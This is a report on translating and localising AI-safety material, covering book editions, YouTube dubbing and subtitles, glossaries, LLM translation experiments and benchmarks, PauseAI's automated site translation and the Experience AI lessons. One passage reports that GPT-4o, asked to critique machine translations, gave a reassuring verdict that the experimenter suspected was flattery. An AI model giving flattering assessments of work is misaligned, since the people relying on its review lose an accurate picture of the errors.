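Commercial publishers did not follow MIRI's priorities. MIRI had considered dropping Bulgarian from the website, but the Bulgarian edition was among the first three printed, while Mandarin readers were still waiting for theirs. French had no publisher when MIRI made its call, and MIRI did not mention a French edition in either of its 2026 updates. An organisation that relies on publishers gets professional translation and distribution to bookshops, but it can't choose which countries come first.

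MIRI wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and it describes a global readership for the book as an important first step towards the political will for international coordination. It has asked supporters to put it in touch with people who could promote the book in the new markets.

Publishers also changed how they presented the book. The Spanish title, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* ("If someone creates it, we will all die"), replaces the English "everyone" with "we all", which includes the reader. The Spanish publisher, Ediciones Destino, found Spanish-speaking endorsers, not all of whom agreed with the argument. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, thought the book was wrong to predict human extinction but right about the challenge of advanced AI systems with their own goals. The Dutch publicity for *Als iemand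 dit bouwt, gaat iedereen dood* stays closer to the original, with a literal title and a translation of the actor Stephen Fry's endorsement. A bookseller's German listing keeps the English title and recommends the book to readers of Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark.

Progress on the website is less evident. MIRI listed the printed editions in its March and June updates but didn't mention any translated online material. Tlön's plans cover three of the eight languages in the original call. A Korean reader may therefore finish the book in Korean and find that the longer answers to common objections are in English.

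### Two earlier books

*The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. The Czech publisher Argo chose it, bought the rights, and gave it to Anna, a professional translator who knew nothing about the subject. She later described the process for other groups.

Translating and publishing the book took 20 months. Anna translated the text between October 2020 and March 2021, then waited until September for comments from Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, two Czech AI safety researchers. Editing took until December, and typesetting, proofreading and printing took until May 2022. The long scientific explanations caused fewer problems than expected because Anna had researched them carefully. The researchers found more to correct in the poetic passages, where a slightly wrong adjective could reveal a shallow understanding of the topic. Anna also found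 mistakes in the English text, three of which Ord confirmed when asked.

Anna met the Czech EA community only after finishing the draft. One member then asked how the book translated a particular term, assuming there was a glossary, but Anna hadn't made one. Local groups could have used a glossary in their own texts, and they could have answered questions during the translation.

The order in which translations of a book appear can be as hard to predict as the time they take. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, an introduction to the problem of controlling AI, came out in English in 2019. CITIC Press published a Chinese edition in 2020, but Einaudi's Italian edition (Russell, 2025) took more than five years.

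Anna advises local groups to approach a respected publisher rather than wait for one to choose the book. The publisher should find a professional translator, and the group should provide experts from the start to answer questions. Self-publishing gives a group more control, but Anna regards it as a last resort, partly because some readers buy books based on the publisher's name.

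## Video explainers: subtitles, dubbing and separate channels

Most of the well-known video explainers about AI risk are on YouTube. The owner of a video can translate it by adding subtitles, uploading a new audio track, using YouTube's automatic dubbing, or starting a separate channel. Subtitles and dubs are attached to the original video, so viewers in every language share one page and comment section. A separate channel has its own copy, which an editor can change freely but must also maintain.

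| Route | Work involved | How viewers find it | What stays in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Translating and timing text, often by volunteers | Through the English video | Speech, text on screen, most comments |
| Added audio track | Translating, narrating and editing sound | Through the English video, where YouTube picks a track for them | Text on screen, most comments |
| Auto-dubbing | Almost none, unless the owner checks the dubs | Through the English video, where YouTube picks a track for them | Text on screen, most comments |
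| Separate channel | Translation and narration, plus titles, thumbnails, publicity and comments | Through searches and recommendations in their own language | Whatever the editor leaves |

When a video is subtitled or dubbed, its title, description and links stay in English unless the owner translates them. The thumbnail is harder to change. YouTube's *Unlock a world of viewers with multi-language audio* describes a pilot that let only a select group of creators add thumbnails for different languages.

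### Subtitles

YouTube can generate English subtitles through speech recognition, but YouTube's *Use automatic captioning* warns that accents, mispronunciations and background noise cause errors, and advises video owners to review the result. A translator who works from uncorrected subtitles will carry any misheard technical terms into the new language.

Viewers used to do some of this translation on YouTube itself. From 2015 they could contribute subtitles, and YouTube's *Hello world* (2017) invited them to translate titles and descriptions too. YouTube later removed the feature, so channel owners had to find their own systems. The *Translation* page of Game Maker's Toolkit, a channel about video games, sends volunteers to Amara, a free captioning website. A short video from the channel explains how to type a translation beside the English captions. Amara then adds the finished subtitles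 to YouTube.

A simpler system is to ask for files by email. Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio with a very popular science channel, does this in the description of *A.I.* (2024), its 17-minute video about artificial superintelligence.

Volunteer subtitles cost the video's owner very little, but they depend on who happens to offer, as the early essay translations on LessWrong did. They also don't help people find the video, since someone searching in Polish is unlikely to come across an explainer with an English title, even if it has Polish subtitles.

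### Added audio tracks

An added audio track replaces the speech and leaves the picture unchanged. Viewers can switch tracks in the player's settings instead of looking for another version of the video, as YouTube's *From X Factor to Jamie Oliver* (2024) points out.

Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast and one of YouTube's biggest stars, gave up separate channels for each language after trying YouTube's multi-language audio feature on 11 videos in 11 languages, according to Fortune's *YouTube stars like MrBeast and Adam Waheed are using A.I.* (2023). His single channel now plays each video in the language of the viewer's region. After a two-year pilot, YouTube began opening the feature to millions of creators in 2025.

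The owner still has to make the dubbed track, usually with AI or a professional studio. The maths channel 3Blue1Brown instead hires independent translators who also narrate. 3Blue1Brown's *Because why not make a booth at my own career fair?* explains that viewers should hear someone who knows and cares about the subject, even with a regional accent. The channel began hiring these translators in 2025 and has ones it trusts for languages including Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi and Russian, though they have not yet translated everything. It was looking for more translators for Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese.

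A narrator who understands the argument would suit AI safety explainers well, because they are less likely to stress the wrong word or read out a mistranslation. Using such narrators would be slow, though, because the channel needs someone in each language who can translate, understands the subject, speaks well and has good recording equipment. A small language may have only a few such people.

Channel owners also have to choose languages. The team behind the chef Jamie Oliver's channel looked at where its viewers lived and began with Spanish and Portuguese. An AI safety channel could do the same, but its existing foreign viewers already manage with English, so it would learn little about people who never clicked on a video because they couldn't understand it.

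### How auto-dubbing works

YouTube's auto-dubbing recognises the speech in a video, translates it and adds a synthetic voice in the new language. The first version could dub English videos into eight languages. By early 2026, YouTube had opened the tool to everyone and expanded it to 27 languages, according to its *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*.

That total apparently includes languages that the software can only translate from. YouTube's help page *Use automatic dubbing* lists 20 languages that English videos can be dubbed into, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian and Spanish. The software can dub Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Persian, Urdu, Romanian, Thai and Swahili videos into English, but the page doesn't list any of those languages for dubbing English videos. YouTube is adding languages gradually, and some channels may get them early.

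YouTube turns on automatic dubbing by default for eligible channels. When the owner uploads a video, YouTube dubs it and publishes the dubs unless the owner has asked to review them first. It may also dub older videos. It skips videos that are longer than two hours, contain copyrighted material, have very little speech, or have speech too fast for a listenable dub. Viewers see an "auto-dubbed" label in the description. YouTube chooses an audio track based on their watch history, but they can set preferred languages or switch back to the original.

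An owner who wants to check the dubs first can choose to publish manually, then play each one on a computer, read its transcript, and publish or delete it. The owner can republish a dub after unpublishing it but can't recover one after deleting it.

The owner cannot edit a dub. If YouTube had the wrong original language for the video, correcting that setting makes the software dub the video again. For any other mistake, the owner can only leave the dub as it is, withdraw the whole dub or upload a better track. As of May 2026, YouTube was building tools for creators to adjust dubs (YouTube, 2026). YouTube may also regenerate a dub to improve it, so viewers a year later may not hear the version that someone carefully checked.

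This is a serious limitation for AI safety. YouTube acknowledges difficulty with proper nouns, idioms and jargon, and an explainer may contain all three. For example, a Polish dub might mistranslate "alignment" as *wyrównanie*, as a language model did when translating an essay. A Polish volunteer could spot the error in the transcript but could not replace it with the local community's agreed term.

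There is little independent evidence about the quality of YouTube's auto-dubbing. Net Influencer's *AI translation for creators* describes a test by its writer, a former translator from French, who gave up on an English auto-dub of a French video after a few seconds because it was stilted and full of mistranslations. That is a single test in one direction, but YouTube now offers a more natural voice in eight languages, which imitates the speaker's pitch and intonation, and is testing software that matches the speaker's lips to the new words.

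Owners can also make their videos easier to dub. YouTube recommends speaking clearly, not letting people talk over each other, and providing translated titles and descriptions. The translations are probably the most useful for a channel with little money, since a bilingual volunteer could write them in a few minutes.

### Separate channels

On a separate channel, an editor can replace everything people see before they press play. Tubefilter's *Content localization can give creators whole new audiences* describes how the company Linguana does this for English-speaking creators. Linguana copies the channel's biography and links, writes titles and tags in the new language, redesigns the thumbnails, and dubs the videos using AI with human supervision. Creators pay nothing upfront but share the advertising revenue.

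Linguana also sometimes lengthens a video to fit the translation, because an explanation that takes 15 seconds in English might take 25 in Spanish, and the picture may have moved on by then. A video of 12 minutes and 45 seconds might become nine seconds longer. The article's claim that local thumbnails greatly increase views comes from staff at Linguana, which is a business partner of Tubefilter. MrBeast's move to a single channel is a reason to doubt that the extra work is always worthwhile.

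People who adapt video scripts need more than translation skills. Electrify's *YouTube Channel Translator & Content Localizer*, a job advert for turning German scripts into English for the documentary channel fern, requires research skills, attention to factual accuracy and experience of writing for video. The applicant must also match the channel's tone and recognise what to change for an international audience. An AI safety channel would need someone with the same abilities and a good knowledge of AI.

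### Kurzgesagt's language channels

Kurzgesagt is the clearest example of separate language channels that carry AI explainers. According to its *Let's create together!*, it publishes in nine languages, with channels in German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean as well as English. Open Philanthropy provided some of the money under a contract that its *Kurzgesagt* describes as covering both new videos and translations of existing ones.

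Kurzgesagt makes the English version first. The studio's *Our video process* explains that a script can go through about a dozen drafts before Steve Taylor, the English narrator, records it, and that the animators then time the pictures to his voice. A narrator in another language therefore has to fit pictures timed to English sentences, or an editor has to adjust the animation. Kurzgesagt does not say which it does, who adapts the scripts, whether those people work for the studio, or whether AI specialists check the results.

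At least one AI video has a German version. OutlierKit's July 2026 automated analysis of the German channel, *Dinge Erklärt*, lists the title "KI - Die letzte Erfindung der Menschheit?" ("AI – humanity's last invention?"). This is almost certainly the German version of the 2024 superintelligence video, which introduces AI as "our last invention". OutlierKit also counts ten German videos about futurism, AI and advanced technology, but doesn't specify how many are mainly about AI.

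It is unclear whether the other seven channels have the superintelligence video. Its English description links to each channel rather than to a translation of the video, so an Arabic speaker who follows the link has to search for an Arabic version that may not exist.

Other people can also translate a video without waiting for its owner. A Vietnamese website hosts a copy of the superintelligence video, which the site's software translated in April 2025, apparently with a synthetic voice. The site lists an estimated translation time of about five minutes. Vietnamese is not one of Kurzgesagt's languages or one that YouTube lists for English videos, so this may be the only version that some Vietnamese speakers can follow. The title is in Vietnamese, but the description, source list and links are still in English. Kurzgesagt probably can't check the translation, and views on the site may not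 appear in the studio's viewing figures.

### AI in Context, Rational Animations and Robert Miles

It is unclear whether two channels that specialise in AI safety, Robert Miles's channel and Rational Animations, which makes animated videos about AI risk and related ideas, have human-made subtitles or audio tracks in other languages. Both may have automatic dubs, since YouTube turns these on by default. Viewers can check a video's settings for its available audio tracks and subtitles.

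80,000 Hours launched the channel AI in Context in 2025 with a video about the *AI 2027* scenario. The launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, did not mention other languages. As the video's audience grew, a member of a Berlin AI safety group suggested starting sister channels in other languages and offered to help with German, although Spanish, Hindi and perhaps Mandarin seemed more important.

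As of December 2025, the team apparently did not routinely translate its videos. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* lists the tasks for each launch, including thumbnails, social media posts, a newsletter and shorter cuts for other platforms, but not translation. The viewing figures imply that the *AI 2027* video lasts a little over half an hour, well within YouTube's limit for auto-dubbing. It could therefore have Spanish and Hindi dubs that nobody at 80,000 Hours arranged. A Mandarin dub would still need a human translator or other software.

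A sister channel would take more work than it may seem. The *AI 2027* video took about 450 hours of staff time and cost around $160,000 in total. A translated version could reuse the filming and most of the editing, but not everything that made the original successful. The team considered it crucial to keep testing new titles and thumbnails after launch, and someone would have to repeat this in each language. The team also advertised the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and a new Spanish channel would start without such a list. Viewers particularly praised the presenter, Aric Floyd, whose voice a dub would replace.

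A Hindi dub could explain the whole argument and then send viewers to a website in English. One person who commented on the launch described following a prominent link from the original video to careers advice and then to job listings. A separate Hindi channel could link to a local group or course instead, if there was one, and viewers could ask questions in Hindi in its comment section.

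## How translations are made, checked and kept up to date

A person can translate a short essay in a few days, and a language model can do it in minutes. Either way, someone has to get permission first, check the result, and watch for later changes to the English text.

### From permission to publication

One English introduction to effective altruism compares spending on pandemics with spending on counterterrorism. A German group that wants to translate it for its website starts by asking the owner for permission. It should also ask for a description of the readers and tone the English editor had in mind, and for editable copies of the graphics, because a designer who has only the finished pictures must redraw them.

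Before translation begins, an editor decides which examples, links and sums of money to change, and looks for an existing glossary. Without one, a translator may use two words for the same thing, as happened with "deceptive alignment" in the Buenos Aires syllabus. Konstantin Pilz, who ran a German translation project in 2022, thought that a glossary of about 25 terms would probably be enough for effective altruism, and that many of the terms already had good translations. "Longtermism", the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, did not. Pilz held a small competition for the best German word and surveyed members of the German public about which they preferred. Some translators keep the English word in parentheses. Others discuss a hard term with their proofreaders and link to the discussion from the glossary.

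The translator then writes a first version, and the editor decides how to translate any expressions that aren't in the glossary. A proofreader corrects the spelling and grammar and marks sentences that are hard to read. A native speaker who knows the subject checks that the argument is still right. A designer translates the graphics, someone reads everything once more, and the group publishes the page. Someone then has to monitor the English page and restart the process if it changes enough.

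Small groups combine these jobs or skip some of them, but skipping the subject expert is risky. Pilz used a translator with no background in the life sciences for an 80,000 Hours article on catastrophic biological risks, and had to rework most of the translation. Pilz found that professional translators could usually convey the ideas of effective altruism well, so the scientific vocabulary seems to have been the main problem. In the Czech translation of *The Precipice*, by contrast, the poetic passages needed the experts more than the scientific ones did. Both kinds of mistake enter in the first translation, and a proofreader who knows only the language can easily miss them because a wrong sentence may still read well.

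### What takes longest

Pilz worked on the German project for about ten hours a week over three months, using translation services and a translator from the EA community. Proofreading took the most time, and Pilz thought only people from the community could do it. When Pilz wrote about the project, some articles still needed a proofreader and none of the texts were online.

Waiting for an expert can take as many months as the translation itself, as it did for *The Precipice*. Few people know both the subject and the language well, and most of them presumably have other work.

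Pilz also ran a small test comparing a machine translation with one by a translator who used AI. The translator's version was easy to recognise and much better, so Pilz concluded that involving a trained translator saves a lot of proofreading. The test relied on one person's judgement, without published scores, and machine translation has improved considerably since 2022.

A pilot project at Open Philanthropy tested whether translators need to belong to the EA movement. An intern, Guille Costa, supervised a few professional translators from outside the movement and a few bilingual EA members as they translated texts into Portuguese. Costa then rated the translations without being told who had produced each one. The best work from each group was about equally good on average. The comparison covered only the best work, so it doesn't show which group produced more bad translations. Costa might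 also have recognised some of the translators' work, having supervised them. Open Philanthropy cautioned that a small sample with one assessor was not much evidence.

Open Philanthropy recommended that bilingual applicants supervise professional translators instead of translating everything themselves. A supervisor would find several translators, give each a few trial tasks, and offer more work to those who did well. The most important skill is recognising a good translation, and one person who has it can review the work of several others. Pilz also advised trying out different translators at the start, and paying them, because volunteers needed more managing and were less reliable.

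### One essay in 17 languages

The experiment in *Translating everything with LLMs* used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead of a human translator to translate "Keep the Future Human", a fairly long essay with a lot of jargon. The experimenter was fluent in Dutch and could read some Spanish, but didn't know most of the other languages. The languages were chosen roughly by which countries mattered to the supply of computer chips, had a seat on the UN Security Council or were among NATO's biggest military spenders.

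Claude first read the whole essay and wrote a short summary and a glossary. It then translated one chapter at a time, with both to refer to, and a program joined the chapters. The experimenter adjusted the instructions to improve the Dutch version, hoping the changes would improve the other versions too. The translations cost $45, or less than $3 per language, including the use of AI to write the program.

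Readers commented on four of the translations:

- **Polish:** A friend found it pretty good and quite readable, apart from a few awkward passages. The essay calls for closing the gates to AGI, but the translation spoke of closing them "before" AGI in one place and "for" AGI in another.
- **French:** Another friend said the content was there but the text had no soul, and expected to be able to tell in a blind test that AI had translated it.
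- **Greek:** The literal meaning was accurate, but the model had translated idioms word for word.
- **Dutch:** The experimenter thought it was fine but clunky, because it stuck too closely to the English wording.

All four readers found that most of the meaning had survived and that the style was poor or uneven. However, three were friends giving a general impression, and the essay has no readers' comments on the other 13 languages. The experimenter also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to criticise every translation. It always had suggestions but gave the impression that the translations were mostly fine, which the experimenter suspected was flattery.

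Even a grammatically correct translation can lose wordplay. The essay's three words for AGI (autonomy, generality and intelligence) still begin with A, G and I in French, but not in Dutch or Polish. The experimenter tried translating a diagram of the three qualities into Dutch with Claude and GPT-4o. Claude's version had more accurate text but put the labels in odd places, while GPT-4o's looked great at first glance but had spelling and grammar mistakes. Both used *generaliteit*, which keeps the G but sounds unnatural. The experimenter kept the English diagram.

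The model's glossary did not always help. It listed the Polish EA community's word for "alignment" as a second choice, but Claude never used that word in the translation. In Danish, Claude switched between the English term and a Danish one. The experimenter thought that a glossary made by people could improve the results a lot, and that others could reuse it for other texts.

Some translations also stopped before the end of a chapter. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and the experimenter had limited each translated chapter to about 16,000 tokens. The first chapter took 1,051 tokens in English, 1,464 in Spanish (39% more) and 1,924 in Turkish (83% more). If those ratios held for the whole essay, a chapter of 10,000 English tokens would take about 13,900 in Spanish, which is within the limit, but about 18,300 in Turkish, so the Turkish version would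 be cut off before the end.

| Language | Tokens in chapter 1 | Compared with English | Longest chapter that fits, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,464 | 1.39 times | About 11,500 |
| Mandarin | 1,541 | 1.47 times | About 10,900 |
| Polish | 1,707 | 1.62 times | About 9,900 |
| Turkish | 1,924 | 1.83 times | About 8,700 |
| Arabic | 2,541 | 2.42 times | About 6,600 |
| Greek | 3,309 | 3.15 times | About 5,100 |

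A higher limit or shorter chunks would solve this. But a publisher who doesn't read Greek might not notice that the last page of a chapter is missing, so it is worth comparing the number of paragraphs in the two versions. Differences in token count also affect the price, since AI companies usually charge by the token.

The experimenter concluded that passably accurate translation of large amounts of text was probably achievable, at least for some languages, but that well-written translations seemed much further off. Material that needs little style, such as short forum comments, survey questions and breaking news, might be a better place to start.

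### Tests with newer models

Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, so research from 2026 gives a better idea of which of these faults remain. None of the tests below used AI safety texts.

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on long literary texts in seven language pairs. Translating about 2,000 words at once usually worked better than going sentence by sentence. An AI judge gave GPT-5.2 90.0 out of 100 with the longer passages and 83.4 with single sentences. The extra context helps a model resolve ambiguous phrases, perhaps including ones like the Polish "gates".

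Tan and colleagues also had the models revise their own drafts and hired professionals to assess the results, which totaled over a million translated words. A simple instruction to improve its translation raised GPT-5.2's score for style and terminology by 6.5 points but lowered its accuracy score by 1.2. In a separate comparison of original and revised drafts by another model, DeepSeek-V3, translators who had a preference almost always found the revised version more fluent. On accuracy, they preferred the revised German version in only 14 of 27 cases, about what chance would produce.

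A second pass is therefore an easy way to improve lifeless French or clunky Dutch, but someone still has to check the meaning against the English. When DeepSeek-V3 polished a translation without seeing the original, the accuracy score dropped by 3.8 points. Human proofreaders who never look at the source text may well make similar mistakes.

The models still mistranslate harder passages. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Contributors wrote or found a difficult passage, translated it correctly, and set rules that any good translation must satisfy. They could submit an example only if the translations from nearly all of the models shown to them, usually eight out of ten, broke at least one rule. One English sentence is about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record, so the nurses must be men, but the models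 used a feminine Czech word for "nurses".

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37% to 44% of a selection of 911 text examples, depending on which model applied the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% to 36%, and Google Translate passed less than 4%. Contributors chose the examples for their difficulty, so these results don't show how often the models fail on ordinary text. An introduction to AI safety is mostly ordinary text, with an occasional difficult passage such as the A-G-I wordplay.

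The most useful result for translators is that when Zouhar and colleagues showed the models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Rules that the models wrote themselves raised it only to 13%. Some of the human rules almost give away the answer, but so does a good glossary. An editor who knows that the AGI acronym will cause trouble in Polish can tell the model how to handle it.

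Reviewers need the same help. Human judges who had not seen the rules gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations an average of 77 out of 100 and the human translations 81. With the rules, they gave Gemini 68 and the humans 91. The human translators had an advantage because they had written the rules, but the judges clearly missed many errors until they knew where to look. AI judges did worse. Without the rules, five of the six scored GPT-5.6 Sol above the human translators. This is a good reason to distrust GPT-4o's reassuring assessment in the 17-language experiment, and to give human reviewers a list of likely errors along with the text.

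It also limits what one can conclude from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), in which three AI models rated machine translations of 500 documents from English into Spanish. The main faults were over-literal technical terms and small truncations, much like those in the 17-language experiment. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and machine translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a less widely used language spoken in Timor-Leste. Human evaluators rated both highly, but the human translations were significantly more accurate and fluent.

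Translation now costs very little. Zouhar and colleagues paid an average of 20 cents to translate a thousand of their examples, of about 19 words each. At that rate, 100,000 words would cost around a dollar. A careful human check costs far more, so a group may be tempted to skip it, but MIRI refused to do so for its book's website.

### PauseAI's automatic translations

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, has built automatic translation into its website. The code is public in the GitHub repository pauseai-website. Under early instructions, a writer added an article as a text file, and the site published it once someone approved it. Under the newer instructions, that approval also starts the translation.

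The software first looks for a stored translation. If it has none for the current text, it can use a language model to make one and save the result in a separate repository, which also keeps earlier versions. PauseAI's guide for developers explains that storing translations this way avoids paying twice for the same translation, lets developers see what the model produced, when and why, and lets them try out changes without affecting the public site.

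In their design notes, PauseAI's developers favour translating whole pages at once, which fits what Tan and colleagues found about context. They also favour improving the instructions to the model over writing more complicated software. They planned to show old and new translations side by side on a preview site and to switch to the new system once native speakers had approved it. Reviewers would continue to discuss translations on the chat service Discord.

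After that, a person may or may not check a given page. Under the instructions, anyone who makes substantial changes to prominent text should consider previewing the new translations. A writer who speaks only English could spot a missing paragraph or a broken layout that way, but not a badly chosen Spanish word. According to PauseAI, the text for some parts of the site, such as the menu and footer, is in separate files that developers must update themselves.

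A Spanish trial in autumn 2025 shows how little checking may come before publication. One of the site's developers, anthonybailey (2025), used Meta's Llama models for the translation. One reader thought the text mostly used the right form of "you", which can be formal or informal in Spanish. This reassured the developer, who concluded that automatic translation could be good enough for the group. A comment about one feature of the text is weak evidence for that conclusion, though Llama was not the strongest model available and a stronger one would probably translate better.

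The remaining obstacles were mostly technical. In October the Spanish version was still a draft, because anthonybailey wanted to fix the links first and tell Spanish readers which pages would stay in English. PauseAI also has code for a separate Spanish site, which can be built from stored translations alone, so that its text stays the same until someone updates them.

There seems to be no public test of how accurate PauseAI's translations are. Its translation system is still the clearest working example of how a small AI safety group can translate a whole site and keep it up to date without a translator for each language.

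### When the source text changes

Jonas Vollmer, who led an organisation that translated effective altruism material into German early on, thought that translating quickly was easy, ensuring quality took much longer, and keeping the translations up to date was harder still. A group has to notice that the English has changed, decide whether the change is worth translating, find the matching passage and get the new version checked. Small edits are easy to put off, and after a year or two the translation may differ from the original in dozens of places that nobody has listed.

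Automatic translation systems detect changes to the English page, but they can also undo corrections to the translation. If a volunteer corrects a mistranslated term on a Spanish page and the model later retranslates the whole page because the English has changed, the mistake may come back. The correction is safer in a glossary or in the model's instructions, where it will also apply to every other page.

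Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Broadly, a tool translates its English documentation with the help of a glossary and a style guide, both written by people for each language. The style guide covers tone, typography, and how to handle jokes and idioms. If a translation and the English page disagree, the English page counts as correct.

Every page on a translated site also opens with a note that a machine translated the page, that the English has changed since it was translated, or that the page is still in English because nobody has translated it. A volunteer group could do something similar without special software by putting the date of the English version at the top of each translation. Readers of the German overview of AI risk from March 2023 would then know how old its description of AI is.

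Groups can also reduce the amount of text they maintain. The computing-education non-profit Code.org did this by dropping several languages from one of its main courses, though it seems to have reversed its decision on at least one. Romanian was among the nine languages to be dropped, but it also appears on a list of supported languages, next to a list of only eight to be dropped.

Code.org's translations also cover only certain yearly editions of its courses, so a teacher whose language is missing from the newest edition may have to use another year's. The class then has a complete course in one language, instead of a new course with some lessons still in English. An AI safety group could likewise translate one edition of a textbook and leave the translation unchanged for two years. This would work well enough for a chapter on what alignment means, but a chapter on what current AI systems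 can do would be out of date long before then.

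## How far materials are adapted, and whether to translate them at all

Localization can fall anywhere between a literal translation and a text written locally from scratch. An editor may change only the examples, links and form of address, or may also change the topics or their order. Some adaptation involves no translation. The Kenyan edition of one school programme, for instance, has new examples but is still in English.

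### Changing only the wording

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has a chapter on rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests. Jay Muñoz translated the chapter as *Riesgos Catastróficos de la IA #5* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) for a project that aims to make EA material more accessible to Spanish speakers. The translation follows the English almost sentence by sentence. It keeps the examples, including Soviet nail factories and the American Red Scare, and the links at the top still lead to English pages.

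Most of the argument comes through accurately, but in some passages the sense or style changed.

| English | Spanish | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "rogue AIs" | *IA rebelde*, *IA pícaras*, *IA renegadas* | Three terms for one idea |
| "proxy gaming" | *juego por proxy* | Sounds like playing a game on someone's behalf |
| "enraging" content | *contenido enojado* | The content is angry, instead of making people angry |
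| "uniquely adversarial" | *única y adversariamente* | Two adverbs and no adjective, so the sentence makes no sense |
| "set in stone" | *fijas en piedra* | A word-for-word version of an English idiom |

The translation of "rogue" matters most, because the word names the chapter's subject. Muñoz used *rebelde* in the title, *pícaras* in the definition and *renegadas* in the discussion of deception. A newcomer could take these for three kinds of AI. *Pícaro* also describes the likeable rascals of Spanish picaresque novels, so it makes the danger sound almost charming. A glossary entry for "rogue" would have prevented the inconsistency, and a second reader would probably have noticed the sentence without an adjective.

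Staying close to the English helps students. Muñoz kept the section numbers and most of the citation numbers, so students can check a difficult passage against the English version. Muñoz also translated career advice by the AI safety researcher Ngo (2023) as *Consejos para una carrera en seguridad de AGI*, keeping the English abbreviation AGI even though Spanish has its own abbreviation for AI, *IA*. This was probably a good choice, because readers of career advice will soon need to search for English sources. The rogue AI chapter is less helpful, because it mentions a work called *Riesgo Existencial de la IA en busca de Poder* but gives only the English title in the reference list, and a search for the Spanish title may find nothing.

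### Changing examples, links and forms of address

The best-documented adaptation is of Experience AI, a set of lessons for 11- to 14-year-olds from Google DeepMind and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity for computing education. The lessons teach AI literacy, a subject related to AI safety that covers how the technology works and how to use it responsibly.

The Raspberry Pi Foundation wrote its AI lessons for British schools and later asked organisations in Canada, Kenya, Malaysia and Romania to review every resource and identify what needed to change. The learning objectives stayed the same, according to the Foundation's *Localising AI education*. The Kenyan partner, Tech Kidz Africa, wanted examples from farming, the largest contributor to the country's economy. The Foundation found an app that Kenyan farmers already used to identify crop diseases, and a DeepMind engineer recommended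 a public collection of photographs of healthy and diseased cassava plants.

In the British unit overview for teachers, Experience AI has students train a model to tell apples from tomatoes and discover that it makes mistakes because they gave it too little data. The overview on the programme's Swahili site has them classify cassava plants instead. The rest of the lesson description is identical and still in English, so a Kenyan student gets an example with an obvious use only if the teacher and the student can work in English.

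The British overview lists about 25 web pages, including videos, data and background reading for teachers. The Kenyan overview omits the list, which makes sense because many Kenyan classrooms have no computers connected to the internet. The Foundation also added activities that need no computer, and videos that teachers can download in advance. Although the editors replaced an obviously British example, they left in an invitation to take part in a University of Cambridge survey, which is open only to schools in the United Kingdom and offers a chance to win £50 in book tokens.

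The Lithuanian version of the same overview has smaller changes. Experience AI opens the English version by welcoming teachers to the lessons, and the Lithuanian version by saying it is glad they chose the lessons. Another change alters the meaning of a sentence about what students do. In English, they explore how models work and also consider the social and ethical implications of AI. In Lithuanian, they explore how models work while "taking into account" the social and ethical significance of AI, so ethics becomes a background consideration instead of something the class discusses. A proofreader who saw only the Lithuanian would not notice this change.

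Translators also had to choose an abbreviation for AI and a form of "you" in each language. Experience AI's Romanian page, *Resurse*, addresses teachers informally and invites them to step into the world of artificial intelligence with their students, whereas the English page offers a unit of six lessons. Experience AI's Estonian page is also informal.

| Language | Abbreviation for AI | Form of "you" |
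|---|---|---|
| Croatian | UI | Polite or plural |
| Lithuanian | DI | Polite or plural |
| Romanian | AI | Informal |
| Estonian | AI | Informal |

Trainers can also add local examples that an editor in Britain would not have thought of. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Why localisation matters for AI literacy* describes a training session in Uzbekistan where one participant showed footage from a cattle market in which an AI tool had classified a person as a horse and a goat as a person. The group then asked an image generator for a picture of Gulistan, a city known for its flat landscape and mosques, and it produced mountains and churches. The participants were still discussing the picture after the break. They could see the mistake at once because they knew the city, as they could not have done with a picture of an English town.

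### Experience AI in Croatian

In Croatian, the hardest decisions were about vocabulary. English computing terms often enter the language before anyone translates them, and a later Croatian equivalent can sound foreign. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Empowering global AI literacy* explains that even "AI" took several rounds of discussion. The team had to choose between the English abbreviation and *UI*, for *umjetna inteligencija*, and decide how teachers should pronounce it.

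The Foundation's partner, Suradnici u učenju, had two teachers, a computing expert and a Croatian language expert, review the translation together. They decided to use a Croatian word wherever one existed and to follow the terms in school textbooks. "Offline activity", which earlier drafts had left in English, became *aktivnost bez računala*, "activity without a computer". They argued that this was partly a matter of fairness, because a lesson full of English words shuts out pupils who don't know them.

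Experience AI took the same care with one sentence on its Croatian site. It translated "lesson plans" as *scenarije poučavanja*, literally "teaching scenarios", presumably because Croatian teachers use that phrase. The Croatian also spells out the full term for AI and adds *UI* in parentheses, whereas the English uses "AI" without explanation.

The work took time to reach teachers. In April 2026 the site had Croatian menus, but its two main units were still marked as English-only. The Foundation announced the Croatian resources that July. The partner reported that teachers on the first Croatian course valued having everything in their own language. However, there seems to be no comparison of how much pupils learn from the Croatian and English versions.

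An AI safety group could copy the pairing of a language expert with a subject expert more easily than the rule against English words. The rule suits 12-year-olds, but university students need the English terms as well. The pairing would help with either audience, and it might have caught the word *pícaras* in the Spanish chapter.

### Choosing different topics

An editor may also decide that readers in one country need different information, or need it in a different order. Horizonte IA, a daily news briefing on AI risk, automates these choices. A graduate of an ML4Good bootcamp built it after concluding that discussion of AI safety was mostly confined to English.

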